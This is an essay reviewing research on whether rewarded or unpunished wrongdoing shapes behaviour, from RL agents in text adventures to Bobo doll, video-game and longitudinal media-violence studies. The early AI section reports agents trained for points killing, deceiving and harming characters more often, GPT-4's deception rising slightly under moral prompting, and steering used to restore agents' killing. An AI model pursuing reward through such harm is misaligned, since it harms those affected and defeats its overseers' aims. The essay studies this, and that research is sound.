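In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the code of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. They named the collection Jiminy Cricket, after the insect who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code to label every morally significant action. Each label recorded whether the action was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scored 3, theft 2 and trespassing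 1, and a failed attempt scored one less than the completed act, with a minimum of 1. The students labelled an action as bad even if the circumstances might excuse it.

The researchers also had expert walkthroughs, which are lists of moves that reach the maximum score quickly. Of the moves that earned points, 17.2% were immoral. In one scene, the player earns points by killing a lizard gruesomely. Elsewhere, players get no reward for helping an old man and can try to injure a butler by blowing pepper in his face without penalty. Because the walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, 17.2% is roughly how often scoring required one. The games varied widely. The expert solved *Deadline*, in which the player is a detective, without harming anyone, and did the most harm in *Zork II*.

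But a point in these games mainly marks progress. If the player must steal a key to get past a locked door, the theft earns points because it solves the puzzle, and the game's author need not approve of stealing. The text may describe the victim's distress while the score goes up. Infocom also did not choose all the rewards, since five of the games had no usable scoring and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the rewards for those. The 17.2% is therefore evidence about what these games reward, and much weaker evidence about how often their thieves and killers are punished.

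*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents a much larger collection called MACHIAVELLI, built from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player picks each action from a list. It has 572,322 scenes and 4,559 achievements, goals that the games' authors set for the player. Pan and his colleagues used language models to label the scenes, after finding that the models did this better than human annotators. The labels cover a dozen kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing, betrayal and deception (including white lies). They also record how much power the player gains and how much other characters suffer.

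*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) discusses a scene from one of these games, *Cliffhanger: Challenger of Tomorrow*. Sir Percy Renfrew, an old enemy, is pointing a rifle at the player and threatening to kill him. The player's ally Alexios appears behind Renfrew with a revolver. When Renfrew turns round, the player can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs from under him. The game has an achievement for eliminating Renfrew, so shooting him can earn a reward that disarming him would not. After enough attempts, a program that plays only for points will learn to assign the shot a higher value.

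The paper calls this shot immoral, but many people would disagree because Renfrew has just threatened to kill the player. The same problem arose in the television counts with police officers who shoot to save a hostage. A clearer case of wrongdoing is the achievement "Kill a Wish", which the player can earn only by being very mean to a child.

### What agents did for points

The programs in these experiments learned by playing the same game many times and coming to favour the actions that had led to more points, a method called reinforcement learning. They received the rewards themselves, whereas Bandura's viewers watched someone else receive them. The experiments therefore can't show what a person or a language model would learn from reading about a crime that was rewarded.

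In the 2021 experiments, a small language model, GPT-2, suggested moves and a second network learned which of them earned points. The trained agent behaved slightly worse in total than an agent that chose among the suggestions at random, committing wrongs worth 3.13 severity points per attempt compared with 2.75. But it also earned 3.7% of the available score instead of 0.9%, so it did much less harm for each point it scored.

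Hendrycks and colleagues then added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, which in effect blocked any move it rated as immoral. The severity total fell by 39% according to the paper's tables (one sentence in the text gives 64%), and the score hardly changed. Shi, Fang and colleagues later reduced immoral behaviour in many of the same games with a small amount of human feedback (*Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, 2024).

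Behaving well may have lowered the agents' scores so little because they made very little progress in the games. Complete expert walkthroughs averaged about 23 severity points, the equivalent of eleven thefts, and an agent good enough to finish a game might lose a lot of its score by avoiding such acts.

For MACHIAVELLI, the most useful comparison comes from a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several kinds of agent on ten of the games. They gave scores as a percentage of the available points and scaled each count of wrongs so that random play equals 100:

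| Agent | Points | All wrongs | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained for points with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Language model told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |
| Trained for points, half steered | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
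| Trained for points, fully steered | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

The agent trained only for points scored two and a half times as much as random play and committed 62% more wrongs. Some of the increase could come from surviving longer, which gives an agent more chances to misbehave. But the agent with a conscience kept 93% of those points and committed only about a tenth of the extra wrongs. The scoring in these ten games evidently allowed the points-only agent to do a lot of harm on its way to a high score, although most of that extra harm was unnecessary for scoring almost as well.

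We can't learn much about current systems from the language model in the table, which is the smallest version of Llama 2, released in 2023. It scored barely more than random play, so its lower rate of killing doesn't show that it could pursue a goal while behaving decently. Pan and colleagues had used the stronger GPT-4. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* reports that telling GPT-4 to behave morally reduced every kind of wrong except deception, which rose slightly. GPT-4 behaved best when it was also told not to care about achievements.

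The steered agents in the last two rows are the new contribution of Mujtaba and colleagues, who wanted to change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. They trained classifiers on scenes from other games to recognise a particular wrong, such as killing. Whenever the agent has to choose, the method mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

Here P_RL(a) is the probability of the original agent choosing action *a*, and P_attribute(a) is higher for actions that the classifier rates as free of the wrong. When α is 0, the agent plays as before, and when α is 1, the points don't affect its choices. The half-steered agent has an α of .5. Each agent is steered against only one kind of wrong, so the killing and deception columns show agents steered against killing and deception respectively.

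Half steering reduced total wrongs to the level of random play, but the agent lost nearly half its points. The older conscience method reduced wrongs almost as much and kept far more of the score, so it looks like the better choice where retraining is practical. Steering is more flexible, and it also works in reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues used it to push agents trained with a conscience most of the way back to their old levels of killing and deception. They also found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games' writers often offered a lie as the alternative to a killing.

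## Experiments that vary whether the aggressor is punished

Few experiments on human audiences keep the violence the same and change only what happens to the aggressor. Most compare a violent film or game with a nonviolent one. Anderson and colleagues accept that the content of a violent scene, such as how attractive the attacker is, can change its effect on viewers, but they report some inconsistent results.

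### The Bobo doll films

The best-known experiments that vary the consequences of aggression are two that Bandura ran with children from Stanford University's nursery school. In an earlier experiment, in 1961, he first used a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown that rocks upright again when knocked over. Some of the children watched an adult punch the doll, hit it with a mallet and shout things like "Sock him", and they later behaved more aggressively than children who had not seen this. Nobody praised or scolded the adult, so the experiment showed imitation but couldn't show how consequences affect it.

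In 1963 Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross varied what happened to the aggressor. They randomly divided forty boys and forty girls, about four years old on average, into four groups. Two groups each watched a version of a five-minute television programme in which a man behaved aggressively in a playroom. In one version he won control of another man and the whole room. In the other he did the same things but was severely punished. For comparison, a third group watched the two men play energetically but peacefully with the same objects, and the fourth watched nothing.

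Each child then spent twenty minutes in a room with a lasso, dart guns and Bobo dolls, and also a blackboard and other quieter toys. A hidden observer, who didn't know which programme the child had seen, recorded the aggressive acts and noted which matched the man's. A second observer also scored eleven of the children, and the two agreed closely.

Children who saw the man win through aggression copied him more than children who saw him punished for it. Many of the children, especially the girls, copied him very little. No group saw aggression that had no consequence, so it was hard to tell how much the victory had encouraged one group and how much the punishment had restrained the other.

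In 1965, Bandura showed each of 66 children one of three versions of a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll. One version ended with a second adult calling the attacker a "strong champion" and giving him sweets and soft drinks. In another, according to Texas Wesleyan University's summary, the second adult called him a "big bully" and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nobody reacted to the attack. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room like the one in the film while observers counted how many of the attacker's acts the child copied.

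The children who had watched the spanking copied far fewer acts than the others, and the difference was larger among girls. Children who had seen the attacker praised copied about as much as those who had seen nobody react.

This similarity between praise and silence matters for television, where most violent scenes bring no penalty at the time. If it holds for ordinary viewers, a brawl that nobody comments on encourages imitation about as much as one that earns the hero praise. But the finding rests on about 22 children per ending, and with groups that small Bandura could easily have missed a moderate difference. Silence may also mean more to a four-year-old than to an adult watching a thriller. The child knows that grown-ups object when someone beats up toys, so if a grown-up does it on film and nobody objects, the child may reasonably conclude that hitting this doll is allowed.

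The punishment in the 1965 film also came straight after the attack. The experiment therefore helps us interpret the count of unpunished scenes, but it can't show whether an arrest at the end of a programme would restrain anyone.

The effect of punishment probably also depends on the viewer's age. In 2001 Marina Krcmar and Mark Cooke showed children versions of a violent television clip that differed in whether the victim had provoked the attacker and whether the attacker was punished. Younger children thought the violence more acceptable when it went unpunished, while older children gave more weight to provocation. This fits Wilson's view that young children judge an act by what immediately follows it. However, the findings concern children's approval of violence, which does not necessarily lead them to imitate it.

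### Learning an act and performing it

The second part of Bandura's 1965 experiment is less famous but more important for his theory. After the ten minutes of free play, the experimenters offered the children stickers and juice for every act from the film they could reproduce. The differences between the groups disappeared. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, virtually all the children could now imitate the adult's acts, whichever ending they had watched.

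So the children who had seen the attacker spanked had learned the attack as well as the other children, but had held back from imitating it. The children who had seen the attacker praised also remembered more of the attack than they had shown during free play.

This counted against an older theory of imitation, which Neal Miller and John Dollard had published in 1941. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, they held that people learn by imitation only if they perform the act themselves and somebody rewards them for it. The children in Bandura's experiment had learned the acts by watching, before anyone rewarded them. In his account, people can learn without a reward, but a reward gives them a reason to use what they have learned.

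The experiment is less convincing as evidence that punishment never affects learning. The spanking came at the end of the film, after the children had seen the whole attack, so it could hardly have affected how closely they watched it. A child who sees the same character punished week after week might stop watching him so closely. Also, if almost every child can reproduce the acts, the test is too easy to reveal small differences in learning.

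A few stickers were enough to make the children hit the doll, even though they had just watched an adult get spanked for hitting it. Bandura can explain this, because in his theory people act on what they expect to happen to themselves, and the experimenter had just changed what the children could expect. But a critic can explain it equally well by saying that small children do what the adults in the room seem to want, so children who hit the doll when an adult rewards hitting are being obedient.

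The most common objection to all the Bobo doll studies is that hitting an inflatable clown is play. Anderson's own definition of aggression requires a person whom the aggressor means to harm, and nobody can harm a Bobo doll, a toy made for children to knock over. Some children may also have imitated the adult to find out what an unfamiliar toy was for. In a replication reported in 1990, children who had never come across a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the adult as children who had.

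This is a serious problem for the claim that the films made children violent, but much less of one for the comparison between endings, because all three groups in 1965 met the same doll and only the ending of the film differed. Something about the spanking made children hold back. But they may have learned only that hitting the clown in that room gets you into trouble. Bandura didn't measure whether they became less likely to hit their brothers.

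### A driving game that rewards or punishes killing

Forty years after the Bobo doll films, Carnagey and Anderson (2005) ran a similar experiment with a video game. In *The Effects of Reward and Punishment in Violent Video Games*, they had students play *Carmageddon 2*, a racing game in which drivers can run over pedestrians. In the original version, players earn points for killing pedestrians and destroying opponents' cars. The researchers made a second version that took points away for the same acts, and a non-violent version with no pedestrians and less aggressive opponents, in which players scored only by passing checkpoints.

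All three versions were competitive, and in the first experiment they were about equally exciting, as measured by blood pressure and pulse. This improved on many earlier comparisons, in which the violent game may have been more competitive.

Carnagey and Anderson ran three experiments, each with different students, who all played for twenty minutes. In the first, players then rated how angry and hostile they felt. In the second, they completed word fragments, some of which could become either aggressive or harmless words, such as "kill" or "kind". In the third, they took the noise test, choosing blasts of noise for a supposed opponent.

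| What the researchers measured | Killing rewarded | Killing punished | Non-violent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile feelings, from 1 to 5 (75 students) | 2.52 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| Aggressive words, as a share of completed fragments (66 students) | 21.0% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| Noise score (141 students) | 177.0 | 125.0 | 116.9 |
| Average number of pedestrians killed, noise experiment | 65.6 | 20.9 | none |

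Players whose game rewarded killing thought of more aggressive words and chose more noise than players whose game punished killing or players of the non-violent version. The latter two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. But both violent versions made players feel more hostile than the non-violent one did. The researchers had expected that constant penalties might frustrate players, and had warned that frustration could make them more aggressive, but the penalties did not lead players to choose more noise.

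Carnagey and Anderson concluded from this pattern that violent games probably increase aggression through thoughts more than through feelings. The evidence for that is thin. They measured feelings, thoughts and behaviour in different people, because earlier work had shown that measuring one changes the others. They also relied heavily on finding no significant difference in hostile feelings between the rewarded and punished players. The difference was 0.26 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.38 for noise, and far fewer people took part in the experiment on feelings, so the two results may not really differ.

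The larger problem is that the amount of violence changed along with the consequences. Players who lost points for killing pedestrians killed about a third as many as players who gained points. In the noise experiment, the rewarded players ran over more than three people a minute. They may have become more aggressive because the game rewarded killing, because they killed more people, or both. Carnagey and Anderson say in a footnote that the two influences "cannot be meaningfully disentangled" in video games.

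They could have separated the two by having students watch a recording of someone else's game, with the same killings in each version and only the score changed. That would also have been a better test of what people learn from stories, because viewers of a crime film gain nothing themselves when the robber escapes, unlike players who earn points for running someone over.

### What a blast of noise measures

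The 2005 result depends on the noise test. Each student first wrote a short essay on abortion and read an essay supporting the opposite view, supposedly by another student. After the game, he received that person's comments on his own essay, which included "This is the worst essay I have ever read!!" He then played 25 rounds of the noise test against this imaginary critic. The computer was programmed so that he would win 13 and lose 12.

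For each round, the researchers multiplied the loudness the student had chosen by the square root of the length, and they averaged the results. Other scores are equally defensible and can give different answers. Suppose one student chooses a loudness of 6 for one second and another chooses 4 for four seconds. The first student is more aggressive if we count only loudness, but Carnagey and Anderson's formula gives the first student a 6 and the second an 8. If researchers choose the formula after looking at the data, they can pick whichever one shows an effect. There is no sign that Carnagey and Anderson did so, but a reader can't rule it out when a field has no standard score. *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression* cites a 2012 conference paper on the "problems and pitfalls" of the test in research on games.

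Two other details make the noise result look weaker. The rewarded players' scores varied about twice as much as those of the other groups, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, so a few students who chose very loud, long blasts may have pulled the average up. The students also rated their insulting partner on statements such as "I think my partner is a good person". The researchers report that they first considered using these ratings as a second measure of aggression, but set them aside because the game had no effect on them. If the rewarding game had made students more hostile towards someone who had insulted them, they would probably have rated that person lower.

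Critics also doubt that the test measures aggression. The experimenter provides the noise, gives permission to use it and offers no other way to respond to the insult. A student may choose a loud blast out of competitiveness or curiosity. In ordinary life, someone who hurts a stranger also risks a fight, an arrest or the loss of a job, but students in a laboratory know that nobody will punish them for pressing a button they have been told to press. This is a particular weakness in these experiments because, if stories teach people that wrongdoers escape punishment, the lesson should matter most when punishment is a real possibility.

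Peter Giancola and Stephen Chermack defended such tests in 1998 against a critique by James Tedeschi and Brian Quigley. Carnagey and Anderson cite that defence when they call their own test a valid measure, and their data partly support the claim. Men chose more noise than women, and students who had earlier described themselves as physically aggressive chose more noise than those who had not. The second result would be less likely if the test measured only curiosity or competitiveness.

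Students who had played more violent games in the past described themselves as more physically aggressive, and the researchers present this as support for long-term effects. But in the same data, past play did not predict how much noise a student chose. If years of violent games make people more aggressive, and the noise test measures aggression well, the heavy players should have chosen more noise. One of those assumptions may be wrong, or the link with self-described aggression may come partly from men both playing more violent games and describing themselves as more aggressive.

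Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. A student who plays a gory game and then gets a chance to hurt someone can easily connect the two. Carnagey and Anderson tried to prevent this with a cover story that the experiment was about forming impressions of other people, and they questioned everyone about their suspicions at the end. They don't report how many had guessed.

Participants' guesses about a study's purpose are a bigger threat to experiments that compare violent games with harmless ones than to this one. Students would most likely guess that violent games make people aggressive, and anyone who acted on that guess would have chosen loud noise after either violent version. But the students whose game punished killing chose hardly more noise than those who played the non-violent version. To produce the whole pattern by guessing, students would have had to work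 out that the points mattered, even though each had played only one version.

These experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, because the students took the noise test within minutes of playing and Bandura's children went almost directly from the film to the toys. Defenders of the experiments think repeated exposure builds lasting habits, but they don't claim that a single game or film changes someone for life. Researchers have to follow people for years to test whether repeated exposure has this effect.

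### Violence on the page

The experiments so far used films and games, but Bushman and colleagues (2007), in *When God Sanctions Killing*, used a written story. They gave students a violent passage and told them it came from either the Bible or an ancient scroll. For half of the students, the passage also said that God approved of the violence. All the students then took the noise test.

The researchers ran the experiment at Brigham Young University in Utah, where 99% of the students believed in God and the Bible, and at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where half believed in God and 27% in the Bible. *Study Finds that Scripture Inspires Aggression in Students* (2007) reports 248 students in Utah and 242 in Amsterdam, so both samples were much larger than Carnagey and Anderson's.

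Students in Utah chose more noise if they thought the passage came from the Bible, and also if it included God's approval. In Amsterdam, including God's approval increased aggression, especially among believers. According to the researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, the effect appeared even in participants who "were not religiously devout".

This experiment has an advantage over the driving game because everyone read about violence and nobody could choose to commit less of it. It also shows that a small change to a text can affect what readers do a few minutes later. But the researchers varied whether God approved of the killing, not whether the killers went unpunished. Readers are supposed to think a killer is in the right if God supports him, as with the superheroes who worried Bandura, but they may still see a killer who merely escapes as a villain. To test punishment, Bushman and his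 colleagues would have needed a version in which God condemned the killing or struck the killers down.

We also can't tell whether the effect depended on God or whether any respected authority would have produced it. A passage in which a king or general ordered the violence might have had the same effect. The stronger effect among believers fits either explanation, since believers presumably regard God as an authority.

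Fiction can have similar short-term effects. *Backbiting and bloodshed in books* (Coyne, Ridge and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which students read a story containing either physical aggression or relational aggression, such as spreading rumours. Pacific Standard's *Reading Fiction Impacts Aggressive Behavior* describes the first, in which 67 students read about a quarrel between a college freshman and her roommate. Students who read a version that ended in a physical fight were more physically aggressive afterwards than those who read about relational aggression. The second experiment measured relational aggression, and readers of the relational story showed more of it than readers of the physical one.

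Each group showed more of the kind of aggression it had read about than the other group did. If the stories had only made readers excited or irritable, this match wouldn't obviously follow. Imitation explains it better, and so does priming, in which reading about a rumour makes rumours come to mind. However, the groups were compared only with each other, so the results can't show whether either became more aggressive than people who had read something peaceful. Coyne and her colleagues also compared kinds of aggression, not endings, so their experiments can't show whether readers would have been less likely to follow the example of a punished roommate.

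Other experiments with violent fiction have given mixed results. In one series that compared reading violence with watching it, the first experiment found no effect on any measure. In the second, people who had read or watched violence were less helpful than a control group. In the third, reading violence increased aggression, but the size of the effect depended on how aggressive and how empathetic the readers already were.

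The most direct test of punishment in written stories concerns lying. For *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues told stories to children aged three to seven and then measured how often they lied. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a real wolf arrives, and it eats him and his sheep. Neither story reduced lying. Children lied less after "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which Washington admits to his father that he cut down the tree and benefits from his honesty.

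These stories differ in many ways besides their endings, so the researchers also tested a version of the Washington story in which he is punished for lying. According to OnFiction (2014), children who heard this version lied about as often as the control group, whereas the original, in which honesty is rewarded, had reduced lying.

This result can be reconciled with Bandura's finding that punishing the attacker discouraged imitation, because the two experiments used different comparisons. Bandura compared children who saw a punished attack with children who saw the same attack go unpunished or earn a reward, and his 1965 experiment had no group that saw no attack. Lee and his colleagues compared a story about a punished liar with a story that wasn't about lying. Children could therefore be less likely to imitate a punished wrongdoer than a successful one, yet behave no better than they would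 have without the story. The driving game fits this reading, since players who lost points for killing chose about as much noise as players who had nobody to kill.

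## Following viewers over years and tracking crime

Researchers who look for lasting effects rely mostly on surveys. A single survey can show that teenagers who play violent games get into more fights, but not which came first. In a longitudinal survey, researchers return to the same people after months or years and can establish the order. That still doesn't establish the cause, because an earlier difference between people could explain both the games and the fights.

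### How temperament can look like an effect of television

Suppose half the children in a school are calm, half are hot-tempered, and what they watch has no effect on them. Each year, a coin toss determines whether a calm child watches one or three hours of violent television a week, and a separate toss determines whether he gets into one or three fights. For a hot-tempered child, the options are three or five hours and three or five fights.

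A researcher who doesn't know the children's tempers compares their viewing in the first year with their fighting in the second. The children who watched five hours are all hot-tempered and average four fights. Those who watched one hour are all calm and average two. Those who watched three hours are a mix of both and average three. The correlation between viewing and fighting is .50, higher than the published averages in this field, even though television had no effect on the fighting.

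Comparing children who were equally aggressive at the start, the traditional remedy, doesn't solve the problem. The children who had three fights in the first year include calm children who fought more than usual and hot-tempered children who fought less than usual. Those who watched five hours are still all hot-tempered and still average four fights the next year, while those who watched one hour average two. Holding earlier fights constant reduces the standardised effect of viewing only from .50 to .33.

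Many longitudinal studies apply this remedy using a cross-lagged panel model. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a study of Chinese junior high school students, calls such analyses crucial for examining which way causation runs. In the invented school, the same analysis would find an effect that doesn't exist.

The better comparison is between each child and himself. A calm child averages two fights in the year after he watches three hours and also in the year after he watches one, so the false effect disappears. The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model does this with real data. It splits each measurement into the person's usual level and his departure from that level at the time, and then relates the departures to one another:

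a(t) = α a(t − 1) + β v(t − 1) + e(t)

Here v is how far a person's exposure to violence is above or below their usual level, a is the same for their aggression, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient α measures how long an unusually aggressive spell lasts. β is the within-person effect, which should be positive if watching more violence makes people more aggressive than usual. The model estimates the correlation between people's usual levels separately.

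Researchers need at least three rounds of data for this. Most earlier longitudinal studies of violent games had only two, according to *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024).

### Children followed into adulthood

The most famous longitudinal study began in 1960, when the psychologist Leonard Eron surveyed 875 third-graders in a semi-rural county in upstate New York. Mothers named their children's favourite programmes, and classmates named the children who started fights. Eron, Huesmann and their colleagues found many of them again at 19 and at 30. Among boys, a preference for violent television at eight correlated at .31 with aggression at 19, but aggression at eight had almost no correlation (.01) with a preference for violent television at 19. Girls did not show this pattern.

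Despite its contrast with the .31, the .01 is poor evidence against the idea that aggressive boys simply choose violent programmes. The boys' preferences at 19 correlated at only .05 with their own preferences at eight, and a measure so weakly related to their earlier tastes could hardly have shown an effect of earlier aggression. The .31 is more impressive, particularly after eleven years, but a boy's temperament could have influenced both his favourite programmes at eight and his behaviour at 19.

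*A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission in 2000, reports that the childhood preference also predicted serious crime by age 30. In the late 1970s Huesmann and Eron surveyed children in five countries and concluded that violent television makes children more aggressive and that aggression makes them want more of it. Huesmann's team traced 329 of the Chicago children fifteen years later. Childhood viewing of violence correlated with adult aggression at .21 for men and .19 for women.

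J. Ronald Milavsky and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 1982, after following several hundred children in two Midwestern cities for three years. Their early correlations became small and non-significant once they controlled for family background and past aggression. Huesmann replied that most of the remaining relationships were still positive, so Milavsky's results were "simply not strongly supportive" of an effect rather than evidence against one. A run of small positive results could reflect a small real effect, but the invented school would produce the same pattern, because controlling for past aggression doesn't remove all of the influence of temperament.

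More recent studies disagree in the same way. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found that boys whose parents had reported that they watched violent television in their preschool years described themselves as more physically aggressive eleven years later. The aggression included hitting someone to get something, as the man in the opening example did for the car keys. Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression*, followed 276 German players aged 14 to 21 for a year and found evidence only that aggressive players chose violent games. The results could both be right, because the preschool study began with much younger children. But neither study separated a person's usual level of aggression from changes in it.

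### A survey planned in advance

Researchers can also make a survey more convincing by committing to their methods before they see any data. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) did this in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, a registered report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they knew the results. They surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, and a parent or carer of each. Because they surveyed them only once, the study can't show whether violent gaming or aggression came first, but it avoided several weaknesses of earlier work.

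In many surveys, the same teenagers rate both how violent their games are and how aggressive they are, so those who enjoy giving outrageous answers can create a correlation by exaggerating both. Przybylski and Weinstein asked adolescents only which three games they had played most in the past month and for how long. A coder looked up whether the official European rating gave each game a violence badge. Carers rated the adolescents' behaviour using five questions from a widely used screening questionnaire.

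About two-thirds of the boys and half of the girls had played at least one violent game. The correlation between time spent on violent games and carers' ratings of aggression was .08. After Przybylski and Weinstein controlled for gender and for how aggressive the adolescents considered themselves, the correlation fell to .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.08 to .10. In earlier surveys, the correlation had averaged .21.

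Critics object most strongly to the control for the adolescents' own view of their aggressiveness. If violent games make a boy quick-tempered and his temper gets him into fights, comparing him with equally quick-tempered boys will hide the effect of the games. Statisticians call this overcontrol. In *Media effects research*, a dissertation written under Craig Anderson, Miles-Novelo (2022) raised this objection and also criticised the measures of aggression and of exposure to violence. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) makes the same case. Its reanalysis coded the violence in the games in more detail, removed the overcontrol, and found the familiar link between violent games and aggression in the same data.

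The objection to overcontrol is sound, but the controls can't have hidden much of an effect here, since the correlation was only .08 before any were applied. The correlation between violent gaming and the adolescents' own reports of physical aggression was only slightly higher (.11). The critics' case therefore depends mainly on the new coding of the games. Przybylski and Weinstein's badge treats a mildly violent game and a gory one alike, but they had also tried a four-step scale based on age ratings, and that made no difference.

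The data show how much the coding can matter. Time spent on violent games had a small positive correlation with carers' ratings of aggression, but having played any violent game had a negative one (−.15) in the paper's table. The paper's text, however, describes all these correlations as positive. The new coding may well be more accurate, but the critics devised it after seeing a result they considered wrong, whereas Przybylski and Weinstein fixed their method before they had the data.

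### Players whose games kept a log

Surveys of gaming usually rely on people's memory of how long they played, which is often inaccurate. For *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (2022), Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues obtained the actual playing times of 2,580 people from the publishers of *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*. Both games consist mostly of armed combat, and *Outriders* includes torture and dismemberment. The players answered three surveys over six weeks, each time rating from 1 to 7 how often they had felt angry in the previous fortnight.

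Johannes and his colleagues used the random-intercept model to compare each player with himself. Playing an hour a day more than usual had almost no relation to anger in the following two weeks. The estimates for both games were slightly negative. For *Apex Legends*, each extra hour a day predicted about 0.01 points less anger. Anger had little influence on play either, since a player who was one point angrier than usual went on to play less than two extra minutes a day.

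But the study is compatible with a larger effect than the fifty-hour figure suggests. At the upper end of the confidence interval for *Apex Legends*, an extra 1.6 hours a day would make a player half a point angrier, and a keen player might easily add that much during a holiday. For *Outriders* it would take an extra 5.6 hours a day, which is much less plausible. The players were also unusual. Fewer than 3% of those the publishers invited agreed to take part, nine in ten were men, and their median age was 33. By the third survey, about a quarter or fewer were still answering.

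The study also measured anger rather than aggression, so it would miss a change in a player who came to think of force as a normal way to settle disputes but felt no angrier. The model also can't correct for circumstances that change along with play. Johannes and his co-authors give the example of a player who has more free time, so he plays more but is also less frustrated. His free time could hide an effect of the game.

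Two teams avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to play for weeks. *What two decades of psychology research say about Grand Theft Auto* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in Singapore in which Scott Teng and colleagues had half of 135 students play *Grand Theft Auto IV* for twelve hours over three weeks. The players became no more aggressive and no less empathetic than the students who didn't play, though their attitudes became slightly more favourable to violence. In Germany, Simone Kühn's team had adults who didn't normally play games play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or no game for two months, and found no lasting increase in aggression. Only 25 of the 77 who finished the study had played *Grand Theft Auto*, so the team could have missed a small effect.

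### The dispute over the Czech teenagers

Both sides of the dispute have analysed the same large panel study with similar models, but they disagree about what it shows. Lacko and colleagues surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start, four times between June 2021 and December 2022. Each time, the adolescents named up to three games they played most. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, using ratings from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for parents. Two trained students scored the games it had not covered. A player's exposure was the score of their most violent game.

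The adolescents also answered questions about their physical aggression, verbal aggression and empathy. Those who usually played more violent games were usually more aggressive, with a correlation of .24 for physical aggression and .12 for verbal aggression. The within-person results for physical aggression looked quite different. The table gives standardised effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

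| Six-month step | Violent gaming on later physical aggression | Physical aggression on later violent gaming |
|---|---|---|
| First survey to second | −.02 (−.10 to .06) | −.10 (−.19 to −.01) |
| Second to third | −.08 (−.17 to .01) | .02 (−.07 to .11) |
| Third to fourth | .06 (−.04 to .16) | .12 (.01 to .23) |

These results give no evidence that violent games made adolescents more aggressive, since none of the three effects of gaming on aggression is significant and two are negative. Two effects of aggression on gaming are significant, but they contradict each other. Adolescents who had become more aggressive chose less violent games in one half-year and more violent games in another. Across all their measures, Lacko and his colleagues tested 24 such paths and found three significant ones, when chance alone would produce about one. This is weak evidence that aggressive teenagers choose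 violent games.

But the intervals are fairly wide. Lacko's team used guidelines that count an effect of .07 in this kind of model as medium and .12 as large, and the interval for the last half-year includes both. Only 1,052 of the 3,010 adolescents answered the fourth survey.

Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, reanalysed the data. Among other things, they objected to the missing answers, the measures, and a model they thought had too many variables to be reliable. They therefore fitted two smaller random-intercept models. They also changed the measure of exposure from the score of the most violent game to the average score multiplied by playing time. They found a strong positive association between adolescents' usual levels of violent gaming and aggression. But when adolescents had played more violent games than usual,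 they tended to be less aggressive than usual afterwards. Teng and Bushman also found that more violent gaming led to lower cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else is feeling.

In June, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, defending the use of the most violent game because each alternative has odd consequences. If researchers average the scores, someone who plays two games scored 5 and one scored 1 ranks below someone who plays a single game scored 4. If they add the scores instead, three mild games scored 1, 2 and 2 count for more than that one violent game. Multiplying scores by playing time is also a problem because the survey never asked how long the adolescents spent on each game. A boy who mostly plays football games and occasionally a shooter would look like a heavy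 player of both.

Lacko's team also accuses its critics, Teng and Bushman, of miscalculating averages. One participant played games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data give 4. Across the sample, their averages correlate at only about .88 with the correct ones. Lacko's team compared its own coding with several others. Using the sum of the scores, or either of two correctly computed averages, changed the significance of four or five effects, while using Teng and Bushman's version changed nine. The effect on empathy also disappeared in a model in which each influence was equally strong in every half-year. The team concedes that its own results are "not fully robust" to the choice of coding, but says that none of the codings consistently supports the idea that violent games raise aggression.

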